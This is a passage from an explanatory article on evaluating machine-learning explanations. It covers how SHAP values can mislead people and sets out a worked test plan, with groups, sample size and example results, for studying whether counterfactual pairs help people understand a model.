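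Collaris and colleagues found a similar error with SHAP values. They asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. SHAP values alone can't show this, yet 91 percent of participants expected a rise or a fall. Some may have relied on common sense, for example that more crime lowers house prices. But the values can also mislead readers. For example, a loan applicant who owes 20,000 gets a contribution of +0.8 for debt because she owes less than average. A reader could easily conclude that more debt would raise her score further, when it would lower it.

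An explanation could come with a warning about what it leaves out. Next to that applicant's contributions, the lender could write: "This compares you with the average applicant. It does not show what would happen if your debt changed." There is strong evidence that people need such help, but only weak evidence that a warning provides it. The explanations in the disease experiment already came with a short description of what they showed. Bove and colleagues added context to their insurance cards, including guidance on how to read them, but this did not significantly increase correct answers.

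An explanation may work better if it answers the question people are likely to ask next, for instance by adding a counterfactual to the feature contributions. Designers should also test the combination, because counterfactual clips with cues helped people recognise emotions in speech but stopped helping when the experimenters added a heatmap.

### A test plan for a new explanation method

Suppose a developer has a method that pairs each case with a version in which one attribute has changed just enough to reverse the model's output. The developer needs to know whether people learn more about the model from these pairs than from a plain list of its outputs.

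For the task, the developer can use the loan formula with the extra penalty, but label the attributes A to E and the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants cannot rely on what they know about lending. A, B and C stand for income, debt and years in the job. D tends to rise with A but has no effect on the output, and E is random. Participants study the material for 15 minutes, then predict the output for 40 new cases, half of each type, with the material hidden and no feedback. A small pilot should confirm that the test is neither impossible nor trivial for people who have seen only outputs.

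Three groups of people each study 40 cases with the model's outputs:

1. The control group sees 40 ordinary cases, sorted by score.
2. The explanation group sees 20 ordinary cases, each next to its changed version.
3. The unpaired group sees the same 40 cases as the explanation group, but sorted by score like the control group's.

The main comparison is between the explanation group and the control group. The unpaired group helps to explain the result. If the explanation group does better than the control group but no better than the unpaired group, the benefit probably comes from the choice of cases rather than the pairing.

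The sample size depends on the smallest gain worth having, which the developer should fix in advance. Here it is 5 percentage points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has n people, the 95 percent confidence interval extends this far on either side of the observed gain:

1.96 · 20 · √(2/n)

With 250 people per group, the interval extends 3.5 points on either side of the estimated gain. If the true gain is 10 points, there is about an 80 percent chance that the whole interval will lie above 5, and if there is no gain, there is about the same chance that it will lie below 5. At £3 per person, which Collaris and colleagues paid for 25 minutes, 750 participants would cost £2,250 before platform fees.

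Participants should take any attention and language checks before being randomly assigned to a group, and the analysis should include everyone who finishes. The developer should also report how many people drop out of each group. Otherwise, a confusing display could look better because its weakest readers were excluded or dropped out.

The main measure is the share of the 40 outputs that participants predict correctly. Afterwards, they say which attributes the model uses, which shows how many wrongly include D. They also predict the effects of ten single-attribute edits and judge a few statements that the material doesn't settle. For these statements, "what I saw doesn't settle this" and "I don't know" should be separate answers. Ratings of understanding come last and don't count towards success.

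If the control group averages 66 percent, these are four possible results:

| Explanation group | Gain | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 5.5 to 12.5 | Success |
| 72% | 6 | 2.5 to 9.5 | A gain, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 69% | 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Inconclusive |
| 67% | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | No gain worth having |

A success would apply only to one small model with numerical attributes. In the wine and mushroom experiment, weights did better on one dataset and rules on the other, so the developer should repeat the test with a quite different model before recommending the method more widely. If real users will be able to see the explanation when they need it, it should stay on the screen during the repeated test.
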